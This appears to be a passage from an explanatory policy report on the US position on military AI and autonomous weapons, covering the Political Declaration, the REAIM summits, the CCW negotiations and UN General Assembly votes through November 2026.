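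The endorsing states planned to meet again in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did. There appears to be no public register of the steps each country has taken, despite the pledge to release information. American officials told Breaking Defense that one advantage of the process was that governments could talk privately. Privacy may make officials more candid about failures, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anything has changed.

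### The 2026 summit and the current American position

The REAIM summits are separate from the declaration. They also include companies, academics and campaign groups, and each has produced its own non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 at the summit | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
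| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The later figure for A Coruña comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which lists Ukraine but not Russia or Israel. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that this was the first summit text that neither superpower supported. The summit ended without a host for a fourth summit.

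The United States sent a smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul and gave no official reason for not endorsing the text. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) suggests that the more detailed measures put off some major states. Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says that Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, also said some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The text's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing, training, and information sharing about national oversight.

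The United States had already accepted much of this in its own declaration, so the subject matter alone does not explain the refusal. The administration's wider view of international AI rules probably mattered too. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, points to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House complained that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations.

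By early December 2026, there was no public record that the Trump administration had withdrawn from the declaration or reaffirmed it. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn wrote in February 2026 that the United States was "stepping back from leadership" in this area. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, they write that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration. That wording suggests the American-led work has largely stopped, although the declaration remains in place.

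The administration accepts some international understandings on military AI. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). China remains the most important country that has not endorsed the declaration.

### Is a voluntary text worth having?

The declaration drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was among the milder responses. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* was harsher, and an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

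The charge of vagueness is largely fair. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten November measures. Steene and Jenks defend the word in the measures on testing and safeguards, arguing that rigor should depend on how much harm a failure could do. That approach is sensible for a text that covers both payroll and missiles, but the wording gives other countries no way to judge whether a state has done enough. The declaration has no inspections, reporting schedule or complaints procedure.

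American officials reply that common practice can develop without a treaty. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper" because it was about what states do and helping them meet the standards. Countries that want to use military AI safely but lack experience can borrow testing methods and training materials right away, so the argument is good for them. It is much weaker for governments that do not want limits. As Depp puts it, talking only to those who already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". The argument also depends on the exchanges continuing, which has been doubtful since the United States stepped back.

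## Why has the United States opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The United States has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons under both Democratic and Republican presidents. Its diplomats argue that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that countries have not agreed on what a ban would cover, that autonomy can spare civilians, and that voluntary standards such as the Political Declaration are enough. In 2025 the United States voted against a yearly UN resolution on autonomous weapons that it had supported twice. That change was separate from its opposition to a treaty, because the resolution did not start treaty negotiations.

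### Where states could make a treaty

Most of the discussion has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

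All 193 member states can vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but a majority can use one to open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013, after a conference that required consensus had failed to agree on it.

Supporters of a treaty therefore face a trade-off. The CCW includes the leading military powers but lets any one of them block the process. The Assembly could go ahead without them, but they would probably stay out of the resulting treaty, which would bind only the states that joined.

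Most supporters of a treaty favor a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, proposed a version that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require effective human supervision. A ship's automatic defense against missiles could remain legal under such a treaty.

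Counts of supporters differ because they cover different proposals. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a preemptive ban. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules at the CCW's conference in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

### The American arguments and the replies

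American officials have good grounds for saying that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution that the United States voted against, affirms this and adds that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with that law. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm fall on people, not on weapons. On this view, a commander who cannot use a weapon lawfully must not use it, and a treaty would add little.

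The ICRC replies that these duties become hard to carry out when the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. Existing law has no specific rule on how much of this uncertainty is acceptable or how long a weapon may search for targets. This answers the American objection, which would be stronger against a treaty that only repeated existing rules. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol on blinding lasers even though the general law already applied to lasers, and the United States later joined it.

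The United States has also called negotiations premature while states lack an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Other governments share the concern. The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of a disarmament session, records Iran's delegate complaining that the scope of the term was unclear. At the same meeting, the American delegate criticized a draft treaty on weapons in space because it did not define such weapons and had no means of ensuring compliance.

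The ICRC answers this objection with a working definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's own definition is similar and has supported an approval process since 2012, so the ICRC's seems adequate for starting negotiations. The objection weakened further on 5 September 2026, when the CCW expert group agreed on a text by consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News, described the text as defining these weapons. Borderline cases would remain, such as a drone swarm searching for tanks that have scattered, but negotiators could address them in the treaty.

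The humanitarian argument is the most substantial of the four. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. In the US *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), American diplomats predicted that AI would reduce unintentional harm by improving commanders' awareness of the situation. That prediction is about information for commanders, however, and does not show that a weapon should select its own targets.

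Human Rights Watch has long argued that machines lack the compassion and judgment that can restrain a soldier. This is a serious ethical objection to weapons that target people, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would kill more civilians. The two-tier proposal is a better reply to the American argument, because it would allow autonomous weapons that attack military equipment under strict limits. Even the 2025 resolution recognizes that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. The American argument is therefore a sound objection to a total ban, but not to a treaty that regulates most of these weapons. It also depends on how the weapons perform in combat, and very little evidence about that is public.

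Finally, American officials prefer guidance that each country can adapt. According to the Congressional Research Service, they rejected a "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment in an August 2018 paper. The United States' *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 resolution about military AI called the country the "gold standard" for using AI and cited Directive 3000.09 as the first national policy of its kind.

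Treaty supporters answer that a government can abandon a voluntary standard, or rewrite its own policy, without breaking international law. This is a real weakness. A treaty makes it harder for a government to change its mind, but the government can still withdraw. When the General Assembly voted in December 2025 on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, several countries reportedly intended to leave that treaty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

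The United States also has a strategic reason not to rule out lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defense officials have said the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. A treaty would help only if those competitors joined and complied. Russia opposes new binding rules, and inspectors might struggle to tell whether a drone's software has an autonomous mode. This is probably the strongest practical argument against relying on a treaty, but it applies equally to relying on the Political Declaration.

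### What the United States has offered in Geneva

The United States has opposed a treaty but has still taken part in international talks. In November 2019, it and the other CCW parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles confirm that international humanitarian law applies, and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Under the principles, states should also review the legality of new weapons, assess risks during design, and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists.

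These principles are not legally binding. They prohibit no specific type of weapon and set no minimum level of human control, so the United States could accept them without changing its policy. However, they gave countries with very different positions a common starting point.

In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully for some other reason. They also describe precautions for other autonomous weapons, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation.

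The proposal has gained a few supporters since then. In its *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), a statement of 23 October, the United States welcomed Czechia's decision to join ten other states in endorsing the articles. It also called the expert group "the best forum" for multilateral work on these weapons.

The draft articles look like a treaty, with prohibitions and numbered provisions. Their main difference from the treaty the ICRC wants is that they apply existing law without adding to it. A country that accepted them would give up very little, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal to use. The ICRC's proposal would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even where a particular attack might satisfy existing law.

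The articles also do not commit their sponsors to a binding agreement. In November 2025 all six of Washington's original partners joined a statement, read out by Britain at the United Nations, that future negotiations must take place in the CCW and must not prejudge the nature of the outcome. The articles could still be useful as an agreed interpretation of the law, since general rules do not specify which precautions a commander must take with an autonomous weapon.

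### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All member states vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. Totals differ between the two votes because some delegations are absent or change their position. The table gives votes in favor, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

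| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |
| 2026 | 163 in favor | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) gives the 2023 Assembly total. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published the committee results for 2024 and 2025 in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 figure is from the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

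The United States switched from voting yes to voting no. The United Nations record of the vote on 1 December 2025 lists it among six opponents, with Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia. China abstained. India switched from no in 2023 to yes in 2025 and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns (India, 2025).

The Biden administration was willing to vote for the earlier resolutions as long as they called for discussion rather than treaty negotiations. The 2023 resolution asked the UN secretary-general for a report, and the 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 text did not require negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed doing so.

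The United States appears not to have published an explanation for its 2025 vote against the resolution on autonomous weapons. The closest official statement concerns a separate resolution on military AI, which the United States also opposed. In it, American diplomats said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They warned of a global system of centralized control over AI and American forces, and said they welcomed discussions with other countries, but outside the UN.

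The same reasoning probably explains the vote on autonomous weapons, but it fits that resolution poorly. The UN General Assembly used the 2025 text to encourage further talks, stress that the problem was urgent, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. It also called on CCW members to finish their work on elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". None of this gave the UN control over American weapons, and the United States could still block any agreement in the CCW.

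The reference to future negotiations was more contentious. Russia, which had voted no in both previous years, told the United Nations that the sponsors were pushing states toward a binding treaty and prejudging the expert group's work. The same objection could also explain the American vote, but US allies with similar concerns reacted differently. Britain spoke for 15 countries that insisted on keeping any negotiations in the CCW and leaving their outcome open. None of the 15 voted against the resolution in the full Assembly, although Poland and Türkiye abstained. A government could therefore hold the traditional American position on a treaty without voting no, which suggests that the administration voted no because of its hostility to UN involvement in AI.

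### The expert group and the November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW expert group had been working under a 2023 mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Both sides could take part because an "instrument" could be a treaty or a non-binding document. The group's agreement in September 2026 completed this stage. It also means that the United States did not block the text, since a single objection would have been enough.

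Arab News reported that the UN text on lethal autonomous weapons was not yet public and that campaigners were already criticizing leading countries for stalling. The ICRC warned that the "unconstrained development and use" of these weapons posed serious legal and ethical problems, according to The Express Tribune's version of the same AFP story, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

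The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message, he urged delegates to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations.

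Countries at UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

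The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the demand to adopt binding rules quickly, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both news accounts put more of the blame for the weak result on Russia, although activists also accused Washington of blocking stronger language. The outcome suits the American position because talks continue in the forum Washington prefers, each country can still block a decision, and the legal status of any agreement remains open. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that a binding protocol was still possible.

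Treaty supporters could give up on consensus and take negotiations to the General Assembly, or hold them outside the UN as governments did for the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. The 164 states that voted yes in the Assembly in 2025 would not all follow them, because they include Britain, Japan and other US allies that want any negotiations to stay in the CCW. The roughly 100 states that asked for binding rules in Geneva are a better guide to support for a treaty.
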